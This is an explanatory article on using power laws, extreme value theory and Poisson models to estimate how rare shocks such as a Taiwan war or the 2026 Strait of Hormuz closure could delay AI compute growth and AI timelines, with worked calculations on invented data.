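# Sizing rare shocks to AI progress: power laws, extreme value theory and the peso problem

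## Rare shocks, AI inputs and heavy tails

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a continuing supply of computer chips, electricity, capital and skilled people, and a war, financial crash or natural disaster could interrupt it. Such events are rare, and most do limited damage, but a single one can do more than all the others combined. Averages and standard deviations describe such data poorly. Statisticians have developed other methods, many of them for floods, insurance losses and wars, and forecasters can also apply these to AI.

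A shock here is a sudden event from outside AI development that cuts the supply of an input that AI development uses, such as chips or electricity. Its severity is its size in a stated unit, such as deaths, dollars, the share of supply lost or years of delay. Delay means how much later developers reach a given level of computing power because of the shock.

Sizing the risk means estimating both how often shocks come and how severe they are, since neither estimate is much use alone. If a country loses power for an hour every year and loses its chip plants to a war once in a century, just counting events would make the power cuts look like the bigger problem.

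### How a shock could cut each input

Chips are the AI input that depends most on a single place. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, so a war or blockade around Taiwan could suddenly stop most of the supply of new AI chips. A war could also cut the supply of skilled people. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that few of them hold. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, expresses doubt that China could win those engineers' cooperation after a war or rebuild the workforce without them.

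Electricity and capital came under strain in 2026. War broke out in late February between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other, and it nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) traces the effects on the AI supply chain. The closure held back a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate roughly 30–40% of their electricity from gas. Capital was at risk because the Gulf states' investment funds, which have invested heavily in AI, depend on oil and gas revenue.

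Even so, Epoch AI expected a long closure to do AI little harm. TSMC's electricity bill for 2024 was about $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, which was small compared with total AI capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year. The analysis sets aside a dramatic escalation of the war. That is reasonable for a newsletter, but a risk estimate needs to include escalation, because most of the expected damage may come from that unlikely case if a regional war would otherwise do AI little harm.

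A cut in chip supply delays AI progress by reducing the available computing power, or compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one way to estimate this delay. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same task. In the paper's model, spending on compute also drives better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A comparison within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, fits that relationship, though the evidence is limited. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips. If it can, a loss of chips would cause a shorter delay than the model implies.

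### What current forecasts leave out

The slowdown in that paper is gradual and comes from OpenAI's own compute projections. Most forecasts of AI progress similarly extend a smooth curve, sometimes with a bend. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of rapid AI development, the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold each year through December 2027, and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold each year.

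The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has since built one of the most detailed forecasting models in the field. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the trend in time horizons for coding tasks, which the evaluation organisation METR measures, and extends it to the point at which AI could replace all of a leading AI company's programmers, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The model allows for slower growth in inputs as the industry runs up against limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. These limits take hold gradually, unlike a blockade that removes most of the chip supply in one week.

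The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. Eli Lifland moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range on both sides. The post describing these adjustments does not mention a war, a crash or a disaster among them. A wide range could cover such events, but a reader cannot tell how much of the width is meant for them.

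The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), came out while Hormuz was closed. It brought the forecasters' dates forward, moving Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, for four reasons: a new version of METR's measurements, results from newly released models, a shorter estimated doubling time for the trend, and a lower bar for the milestone. The war was not among the reasons, but given Epoch AI's assessment a week later, leaving it out probably made little difference to the dates.

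A war over Taiwan would be harder to leave out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that such a war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes advanced AI seriously. At the time, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027, which the author thought perhaps a bit high, and 37% before 2030. The author accepts that forecasters may leave outside shocks out of a model, but asks them to state the omission clearly and, if the chance of a shock is significant, to estimate it. One of the model's developers replied in the comments, objecting to how the post described the group's dates but not addressing the war.

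The AI Futures Project partly answered the request in August 2026, though with a different concern in mind. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stated that their forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it had not made this clear before. Its supplementary material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about them and some had assumed the opposite. Their example of a slowdown is government intervention. If the condition is read broadly, it also excludes wars and earthquakes, and the published dates apply only to a world without them.

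The wording changed again in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An invasion of Taiwan would slow AI down but would not normally be called a deliberate slowdown, so the forecast, taken literally, covers worlds in which an invasion happens. Yet most of the simple methods behind it extrapolate a recent rate of progress, such as the growth in the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic.

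Forecasters can fairly reply that they have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found most of them too slow, including his own attempt to continue the trend. Progress outran the forecasts even though those 18 months included a moderate shock, the Iran war. But the period included no severe shock, and that absence is weak evidence that none will come. Economists call this difficulty the peso problem.

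Leaving out the risk of war makes little difference to a forecast for next year, but it matters much more in the late part of a wide range. There is little time for a war to affect a milestone one year away, and the forum post concedes that ignoring an unrelated war was reasonable when many people expected a takeoff in 2027. Lifland's range for the Automated Coder was still wide in August, with a 90th percentile of 2070.

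### Heavy tails and power laws

To put a number on what the forecasts omit, a forecaster needs a curve for severity. The familiar choice, the normal distribution, fails for shocks because it makes large values almost impossible. Adult heights follow it fairly well. If the mean is 1.7 metres and the standard deviation about 10 centimetres, a height of 2.72 metres lies some ten standard deviations above the mean, and the normal distribution gives it a chance of roughly 1 in 10^24. (The one man known to have reached that height had an overactive pituitary gland.)

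Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as their real heights. Nearly 60,000 people would be 2.72 metres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, at 381 metres, while 180 million would be only 17 centimetres tall. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a single exact power law. Someone measuring these people one at a time would record long runs of tiny heights, then one so large that the average so far would jump. Until then, they could easily have concluded that heights were small and stable.

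A heavy tail is a distribution in which the chance of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. Write X for the severity of a shock and P(X > x) for the chance that it exceeds x. The tail is heavy if, for every positive number c, however small,

e^(cx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows.

A power law, or Pareto tail, is the best-known case. Above some threshold u,

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a), for x ≥ u.

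The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The formula applies only to observations above the threshold, which count as the tail, because real data seldom follow a power law down to the smallest values.

A power law differs from a normal distribution in how much rarer a shock becomes when its size doubles. Under a normal distribution, a value more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times rarer than one more than two above it, and a value more than eight above it is about 50 billion times rarer still. Under a power law with tail exponent a, each doubling of the size divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^a, whatever the starting size. When a is 0.53, 2^a is only 1.44, so 69% of shocks that exceed a given size also exceed twice that size, and 30% exceed ten times that size.

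Clauset lists earthquakes, floods, forest fires, riots and terrorist attacks among the events whose sizes a power law describes well. That is a reason to try a power law on shocks to AI, though it doesn't prove that one fits.

### Three ways to state the weight of a tail

Authors report tail weight in three different numbers, and mixing them up leads to large errors. The tail exponent a belongs to the chance of exceeding x. Many papers give the density exponent α instead, which belongs to the probability density, the curve whose area gives probabilities. Differentiating the formula above gives the density

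p(x) = (a/u) · (x/u)^(−(a+1)),

so α = a + 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, uses the shape parameter ξ (xi), which for a power law equals 1/a. A heavier tail has a smaller a and a smaller α but a larger ξ.

For example, Clauset estimates a density exponent of 1.53 for the battle deaths of large interstate wars. The tail exponent is therefore 1.53 − 1 = 0.53, and the shape parameter is 1/0.53, or about 1.9. A reader who mistook 1.53 for the tail exponent would put the chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold at 0.09%, when the correct figure is 8.7%.

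| Density exponent α | Tail exponent a | Shape parameter ξ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.9 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | finite | infinite |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | finite | infinite |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | finite | finite |

The mean is infinite when a is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less. To see why, suppose we divide severities into bands, each with an upper limit ten times that of the band below. With a = 0.53, shocks in each band are 10^0.53, or about 3.4, times rarer than in the band below, but ten times larger. Each band therefore adds about three times as much to the mean as the band below, and the sum grows without limit. If a is above 1, frequency falls faster than size grows, and the sum converges to a·u/(a − 1). The variance depends on squared sizes, which grow a hundredfold from band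 to band, so a must exceed 2 for that sum to converge.

No real shock is infinitely large. The world cannot, for example, lose more than all of its chip supply. In practice, an infinite mean indicates that the average size of past shocks will keep jumping as new ones occur, no matter how many have already been recorded.

The same arithmetic explains how one event can outweigh all the rest. In a sample of a thousand people, the tallest accounts for about 0.1% of the combined height. For a power law with a below 1, the chance that the largest event exceeds the sum of all the others approaches sin(πa)/(πa) as the record grows, with the angle in radians. At a = 0.53 that is about 60%. The average of such a record therefore depends mostly on its largest event, or on the lack of a very large one.

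### From a rate and a severity to a probability

The other half of the estimate is timing. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If shocks above the threshold arrive at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, the chance of exactly k of them in T years is

P(k shocks) = (λT)^k · e^(−λT) / k!

and the chance of none is e^(−λT). Such a process has no memory. Twenty quiet years do not make a shock overdue, and a shock last year does not make another one less likely.

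To combine the rate with the severity, suppose that the size of each shock does not depend on when it arrives. Only a fraction P(X > x) of shocks exceed size x, so shocks of that size form a Poisson process of their own, with the lower rate λ · P(X > x). The chance of at least one in T years is one minus the chance of none. With a power law for severity, this gives

P(at least one shock above x in T years) = 1 − e^(−λT·(x/u)^(−a)).

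In an invented example, shocks above the threshold come once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and the tail exponent is 0.53. The fraction of these shocks that are at least 100 times the threshold is 100^(−0.53) = 0.087. The expected number that large in ten years is 0.2 × 10 × 0.087 = 0.174, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.174), or 16%. The chance in a single year is 1.7%.

If the tail exponent is 1.5 and everything else stays the same, the ten-year chance falls from 16% to 0.2%. Doubling the rate of shocks instead raises the chance from 16% to only 29%. For very large shocks, an error in the tail exponent can distort the estimate far more than an error in the rate.

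The formula can also be solved for the severity that corresponds to a given probability. With the same rate, the severity that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in ten years is about 260 times the threshold if a is 0.53, but about 7 times if a is 1.5.

The assumptions that shocks are independent and arrive at a constant rate can both fail for AI. A war over Taiwan could set off a market crash, so that one shock causes another and the supply of chips and capital falls together. The rate may also change as tensions rise or as companies build chip plants elsewhere. A forecaster can account for a changing rate by replacing λT with the sum of the rates for each year. If shocks trigger one another, the simplest further step is to count the whole chain as one event and measure its combined severity.

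## Choosing a unit for the size of a shock

A rate and a tail exponent give the chance of a shock above size x, but a forecaster must also choose what x measures. The longest records measure wars in deaths and disasters in dollars, which are both poor guides to how a shock would affect AI.

### Deaths, dollars and shares of supply

The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 may have killed several hundred thousand people, but AI chip production continued as before. Attacks on shipping during the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz killed about 25 people, yet the closure was the largest disruption to the world's energy supply since the 1970s. A blockade of Taiwan could likewise stop most of the world's advanced chip production while killing so few people that it would rank near the bottom of a list of wars by deaths.

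Dollars are a misleading unit because an input can cost very little compared with the products that depend on it. Chip plants use helium to cool silicon wafers and as an inert gas. Experts told Fortune (2026) that helium is a small part of the cost of making a chip, but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, a semiconductor industry publication, finds no good substitute for it. A helium shortage worth little at market prices could therefore delay the production of chips worth far more, while a hurricane that destroys tens of billions of dollars' worth of houses may not affect AI. Prices also change during a shock, so a manufacturer can earn more money in a chip shortage while making fewer chips.

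The share of an input's supply that the world loses is a better measure, but it leaves out how long the loss lasts and gives no way to compare a 20% loss of gas with a 20% loss of chips. Measuring shocks by delay solves both problems, because a forecaster can convert any loss of computing power into extra time. Most forecasts of AI progress are also dates, so a forecaster can simply add the delay to them.

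### From lost computing power to delay

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows exponentially at rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting size. If the stock triples each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. A shock then destroys a fraction b of the stock at once, and the remaining 1 − b goes on growing at the same rate. The delay D is the time it takes to grow back to the old level:

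(1 − b) · e^(gD) = 1, so D = ln(1/(1 − b)) / g.

Losing half the stock delays progress by one doubling time. Losing 90% delays it by a little over three, since the stock has to grow tenfold to recover. If the stock triples each year, the delays are about 0.6 and 2.1 years.

Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a tripling was realistic for that year. Growth has slowed since. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year, compared with an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in an earlier Epoch AI dataset.

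Another current figure measures new supply instead of the stock. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. If new supply keeps growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, because older chips become a negligible part of it.

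| Growth per year | Rate g | Delay if half is lost (years) | Delay if 90% is lost | Delay if 99% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 1.19 | 0.58 | 1.93 | 3.86 |
| 3-fold (stock in 2025) | 1.10 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 4.19 |
| 2.6-fold (latest figure for capacity) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 2.41 | 4.82 |
| 2.5-fold (new supply since 2024) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.51 | 5.03 |

The same loss causes a longer delay when growth is slower. Every delay is 15% longer at 2.6-fold growth than at threefold growth. The calculations below use 2.6-fold growth.

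The formula assumes that the shock leaves the growth rate unchanged. High chip prices after a loss could attract investment and speed up the recovery, while damage to chip plants would slow it. The delay for the world can also differ from the delay for a leading AI company. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading companies. A rich company could therefore make up part of its loss by renting chips that others now use.

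A sudden loss of half the stock is hard to imagine short of a very large war, because the chips sit in many data centers in many countries. According to a summary of findings by Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though larger ones may have opened since. The chips that Broadcom shipped for Google's TPU line in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, so losing the whole data center would remove about a third of the computing power that one supplier ships in three months.

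### Turning a bounded loss into an unbounded number

A power law has no upper limit, but b can never exceed 1. One way round this is to replace b with

z = 1/(1 − b),

the factor by which the stock shrinks. A loss of 50% gives z = 2, a loss of 90% gives z = 10, and a loss of 99% gives z = 100. As b approaches 1, z grows without limit, so a power law can describe it. The economists Robert Barro and Tao Jin use the same transformation for collapses in national output and consumption.

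In terms of z, the delay is simply ln(z)/g. The logarithm has a large effect on the tail. What follows is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose z follows a power law above a threshold u, so that P(Z > z) = (z/u)^(−a). The delay exceeds d years exactly when z exceeds e^(gd). Substituting this into the power law gives

P(D > d) = (e^(gd)/u)^(−a) = u^a · e^(−agd), for d ≥ ln(u)/g.

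This is an exponential tail with rate a·g, so the delay is by definition not heavy-tailed, however small a is.

If a = 0.53, the tail exponent for battle deaths in large wars, and growth is 2.6-fold per year, the rate a·g is 0.51 per year. The chance that a delay lasts longer than a given time then falls by a factor of about 1.7 for each year added to that time, and only 1% of delays longer than one year are also longer than ten. If the delay itself followed a power law with the same exponent, 30% would be. The mean of z is infinite, but delays that pass the threshold exceed it by only about two years on average.

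The result depends on growth resuming immediately after the shock and staying steady. Under those conditions, a stock that grows 2.6-fold a year recovers from a 99% loss in under five years. A fitted tail that looks alarming in z can therefore look small when measured in years of recovery.

### When new supply stops

Most threats to the chip supply would leave existing chips running. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, would stop deliveries of new chips but would not shut down data centers in Texas. The delay would grow gradually as the stock of chips fell further below the level it would otherwise have reached.

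Suppose the world loses a fraction f of its new supply for T years, while the rest keeps growing along its old path. Assume also that new supply and the stock were both growing at rate g before the shock, and that no chips wear out. Without the shock, the stock would grow from 1 to e^(gT) in that time. With it, the stock gains only 1 − f of the increase and reaches

1 + (1 − f)(e^(gT) − 1).

Compared with the level it would have reached, the stock is short by the fraction b = f · (1 − e^(−gT)). Putting this b into the formula for a sudden loss gives the delay at the end of the interruption:

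D = ln(1 / (1 − f(1 − e^(−gT)))) / g.

For f below 1, the delay levels off at ln(1/(1 − f))/g as T grows, because e^(−gT) shrinks toward zero. If f is 1, then D = T, so a complete two-year stop causes a two-year delay at any growth rate.

| Share of new supply lost | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.52 | 2.33 | 2.41 |
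| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | none |

(Delays are in years, at 2.6-fold growth.)

The limit exists because the surviving supply keeps growing. If a tenth of the supply survives and grows 2.6-fold a year, it returns to the original size after 2.4 years. From then on, the supply follows its old path 2.4 years late.

Without that growth, the delay has no limit. If no plant is damaged but new supply stays at its current level for five years, the stock grows 5.8-fold instead of 119-fold, and the delay is 3.2 years. That is longer than the delay from losing 90% of new supply for five years while the rest grows. If new supply falls by 90% and then stays flat for the five years, the delay is 4.6 years.

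A heavy tail in delay must therefore come from how long growth stops. If the length of these stops follows a power law, the delay has an equally heavy tail. Losing a larger share of supply cannot by itself produce a heavy tail as long as some supply survives and keeps growing.

How long growth could stop depends partly on how fast companies can build new plants. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Rebuilding a plant for an existing technology should take less time because it would skip the development, but it would not restore the growth that comes from better chips.

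The length of the delay also depends on how production recovers. After a complete stop of one year, the world is one year behind when supply returns. The delay shrinks to about 0.3 years within another year if the plants go straight to the output they would have reached without the stop, but it remains a full year if they restart at their old output and grow from there. The faster recovery requires companies to keep building plants and buying equipment during the stop, which would be difficult in a war.

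The same formula can also be used for a loss of capital. A financial crash that halved purchases of AI chips for two years would cause a delay of about 0.6 years if purchases otherwise followed their old path. Power cuts idle chips without destroying them, so the delay is at most the length of the cut. A loss of skilled people is harder to convert into a delay, and the formula applies only to the part of the loss that reduces chip production.

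All these figures are for computing power. AI systems can still improve while the chip supply is down, because researchers can find better algorithms with the chips they have. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI's summary. Part of that fall comes from better chips and would stop if the chip supply did. The rest might slow too, since algorithm research also uses compute. The delay in AI capabilities is close to the delay in compute if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, and shorter if it slows less.

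### The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz is a recent test of how much delay a large loss of inputs causes. Iran has blocked most shipping since 28 February 2026. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but the truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran struck several commercial ships.

Even the size of the closure depends on the unit. In early December, ships visible to tracking systems were crossing at 6% of the pre-war rate of about 138 a day (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, 2026). That count misses a lot of traffic, because Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers that had switched off their transponders (Tan, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, 2026). Preliminary estimates for mid-October put the flow of oil through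 the strait at about 82% of its pre-war level.

For AI, gas and helium mattered more than oil. The world initially lost a fifth of its liquefied natural gas supply, and it lost about a third of its helium supply. Most of the lost helium came from Ras Laffan, a gas complex in Qatar that Iran attacked in March. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* reports that, because of the damage, helium production could not restart at once even if the strait reopened. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* reports that about 200 of the special containers that carry helium were also stranded.

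Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. In *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, Hsiao (2026) considers the country's chipmakers more dependent on Qatar than any other major buyer.

In April, Epoch AI argued that chipmakers would still get what they needed because they could outbid almost everyone else. In its rough example, TSMC spends about $5,000 to make a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000, which leaves plenty of room to pay more for gas or helium. One estimate puts the semiconductor industry's share of world helium use at 24%, and two-thirds of the supply was left, so there was enough for every chipmaker if other users went without. The author, an expert on the economics of compute, admitted to knowing much less about helium.

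Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, was more pessimistic in March, when he told reporters that a "tsunami" was coming but was still a thousand miles offshore. He also told Fortune that suppliers ration helium by importance in a shortage, and that chipmaking and medicine come first. A severe shortage can therefore hit balloon sellers and research laboratories long before it reaches TSMC.

#### What happened to chip output

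In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, finance chief Wendell Huang said the company bought helium from several regions, held safety stocks and expected no near-term impact on its operations. Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied gas through at least May. Huang did expect some chemical and gas prices to rise. By July, the company no longer mentioned helium or gas supply in its prepared remarks.

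TSMC's revenue grew throughout the closure, from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $40.2 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, above the top of the company's forecast, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on the October earnings call. Over the same period, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from above 30% to about 44%.

Revenue is measured in dollars, so higher prices can hide lower output. Other evidence is consistent with the revenue figures, however. TSMC reported that it was using more of its capacity in the second quarter, which would be odd if a shortage of materials had idled its plants. Its profit margin fell slightly in the third quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to growing shipments of its newest chips. The number of TPUs Broadcom shipped also rose by about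 65% between the second and third quarters, and their total computing power doubled.

The helium shortage was real. The spot price at least doubled between March and July, according to industry estimates in 李's *霍尔木兹风险蔓延*, another Chinese-language report, and chipmakers were drawing on their stocks and looking for new suppliers. Yu (2026) traces Asian buyers' shift from Qatar to the United States in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* found that the shortage was still affecting a range of industries. The US government classed helium as a critical material the same month because of its role in chipmaking, St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

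#### Data centers and Gulf money

Epoch AI had expected more trouble for data centers and investment than for chip plants. It thought finished data centers would keep running, since the electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year and renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. Planned data centers in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, because a 10–20% rise in total costs could lead companies to cancel some of them. Those companies might then build in the United States instead, where gas prices had stayed stable.

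Iran hit Amazon and Oracle data centers in the Gulf, and its Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI with a planned first stage of more than one gigawatt. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. It rated Gulf funding the part of the AI supply chain most at risk. Gulf investments in AI had reportedly reached $300 billion, though Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies.

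World compute capacity still grew 2.6-fold in a year, so any loss of Gulf projects and money so far has been too small to stop the worldwide expansion. That figure does not show whether individual Gulf projects went ahead. A fall in funding might also not appear in it yet, because a project that loses its investors in 2026 may not have needed chips until 2027 or 2028.

#### The closure measured as delay

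A forecaster in March might have assumed that chip output would fall by the same share as the world's helium supply. Losing a third of new chips for nine months gives a delay of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Using Taiwan's 88% dependence on Qatar for helium instead gives 0.63 years, or more than seven months.

The actual delay was almost certainly shorter than either. If the closure caused the entire slowdown from threefold growth in 2025 to 2.6-fold growth, a year of growth at the lower rate equals ln 2.6 / ln 3 = 0.87 years at the higher rate, so the delay was at most 0.13 years, or about seven weeks. (The two growth figures may not be comparable.) Even that is probably too high, because new supply had been growing only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and growth of the stock would have slowed toward that rate without a war.

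Stocks and substitutes explain most of the gap between the helium lost and the chips lost. In the formula, stocks shorten T, because chip output does not fall until they run out, and substitutes reduce f. TechInsights reports that TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, so it needs to buy only the rest. The United States and Canada produced 46% of the world's helium in 2025, which gave buyers other suppliers. A forecaster who leaves out these buffers will overstate the delay from losing a minor input, and the error is largest for short interruptions.

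Buffers like these would help much less in a war over Taiwan. Chipmakers could outbid other helium users because they needed only about a quarter of the world's supply. If the plants that make nearly all advanced chips stopped, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the few chips still being made. But once stocks ran out, they couldn't buy enough chips at any price to keep the world's compute growing at its old rate.

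## Fitting a power law and testing it against other curves

After listing past shocks in a suitable unit, a forecaster estimates the tail exponent from them. A popular procedure, which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), is to estimate the exponent, choose the threshold, check whether a power law is plausible, and compare it with other curves.

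This example uses twelve invented shocks, with severities of 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 24, 30, 40, 60, 120 and 600 hours of the world's chip output lost. The threshold u is 10 hours.

### Why a straight line on a log-log plot misleads

Taking logarithms of the power law P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a) gives

ln P(X > x) = −a · ln(x/u),

which is a straight line with slope −a if both axes are logarithmic. Since Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century, researchers have plotted their data this way, drawn a line through the points and read off the slope.

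Other distributions can also look straight on such a plot. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. A high r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is therefore only weak evidence of a power law.

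The slope can also be badly wrong. The same paper tested several methods on 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to a histogram gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the width of the bars. Fitting a line to the cumulative plot, which shows the share of values above each size, gave 2.487. This estimate is close, but its calculated standard error was only 0.0003, so the true value was more than 40 standard errors away. The standard error was too small because ordinary regression assumes independent errors, while neighbouring points on a cumulative plot count almost the same observations.

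### Estimating the exponent

Maximum likelihood avoids these problems. It picks the exponent under which the observed data would have been most probable. For n severities above the threshold, the logarithm of that probability (strictly, of the probability density) is

n · ln(a) − n · ln(u) − (a + 1) · Σ ln(x/u),

where Σ means the sum over all n severities. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

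a = n / Σ ln(x/u), or equivalently α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x/u).

The standard error of either exponent is about a/√n.

For the twelve shocks, the values of ln(x/10) are 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.41, 0.53, 0.69, 0.88, 1.10, 1.39, 1.79, 2.48 and 4.09, which add up to 13.90. The tail exponent is therefore 12/13.90 = 0.86, with a standard error of 0.86/√12 = 0.25, and the density exponent is 1.86. Since the tail exponent is below 1, the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

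Without the largest of the twelve shocks, the sum falls to 9.81 and the tail exponent rises to 11/9.81 = 1.12, with a standard error of 0.34. The mean becomes finite, at about 92 hours. The chance that a shock above the threshold removes at least a year (8,760 hours) of the world's chip output falls almost sixfold, from 0.29% to 0.05%. If we instead keep all twelve and add a thirteenth that removes a full year of output, the exponent falls to 0.63 and the chance rises to 1.4%.

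A forecaster has no reason to drop the 600-hour shock from the final estimate. Removing it only tests how much the estimate depends on that one shock.

With twelve observations, the simple standard error is too small and the estimated exponent is about 9% too high on average. If the data follow a power law above 10 hours, an exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for a of 0.45 to 1.42. Across that interval, the chance of losing a year's output falls from 4.9% to 0.007%. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb.

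The formula assumes that severity can take any value, but deaths are whole numbers. For whole numbers starting at 1, it gave a density exponent of 4.46 instead of 2.5. Replacing the threshold u with u − ½ makes the formula accurate to about 1% if u is at least 6. Some records give only a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, and Virkar and Clauset (2012) adapted the whole procedure to such data.

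### Choosing the threshold

In the example the threshold was given, but with real data the analyst has to choose it. Setting it too low includes small shocks that do not follow the power law, which biases the exponent, and setting it too high discards useful data.

Clauset and colleagues try each observed value as a threshold. For each one they fit the exponent and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve:

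D = max |S(x) − F(x)|,

where S(x) is the share of the tail observations at or below x and F(x) is the share that the curve predicts. They choose the threshold with the smallest D. For the twelve shocks and a threshold of 10 hours, D is 0.08. The gap occurs just below 11 hours, where the curve predicts 8% of the shocks and the data contain none.

In the authors' simulations, the method estimated thresholds well when about 1,000 or more observations lay in the tail. Few records of wars or disasters are that long. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and cites a later mathematical analysis of this method. That analysis found that the method tends to set the threshold too high, and that the resulting exponent has a larger error than a well-chosen threshold would give.

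A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty in both the threshold and the exponent by resampling the data with replacement about 1,000 times, repeating the whole fit each time, and measuring the spread of the results.

### What a p-value shows

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data, even if they look nothing like a power law. The third step therefore checks the fit against simulated data:

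1. Generate an artificial data set of the same size as the real one. Above the threshold, draw values from the fitted power law. Below it, draw from the real observations.
2. Fit a power law to the artificial data from scratch, including the threshold, and measure D from that new fit.
3. Repeat this about 2,500 times, which makes the result accurate to about 0.01.
4. Calculate the p-value, the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real data.

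Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A low p-value means that data drawn from a power law would seldom lie so far from their fitted curve. It therefore counts against the power law, whereas in many other tests a low p-value supports the researchers' theory.

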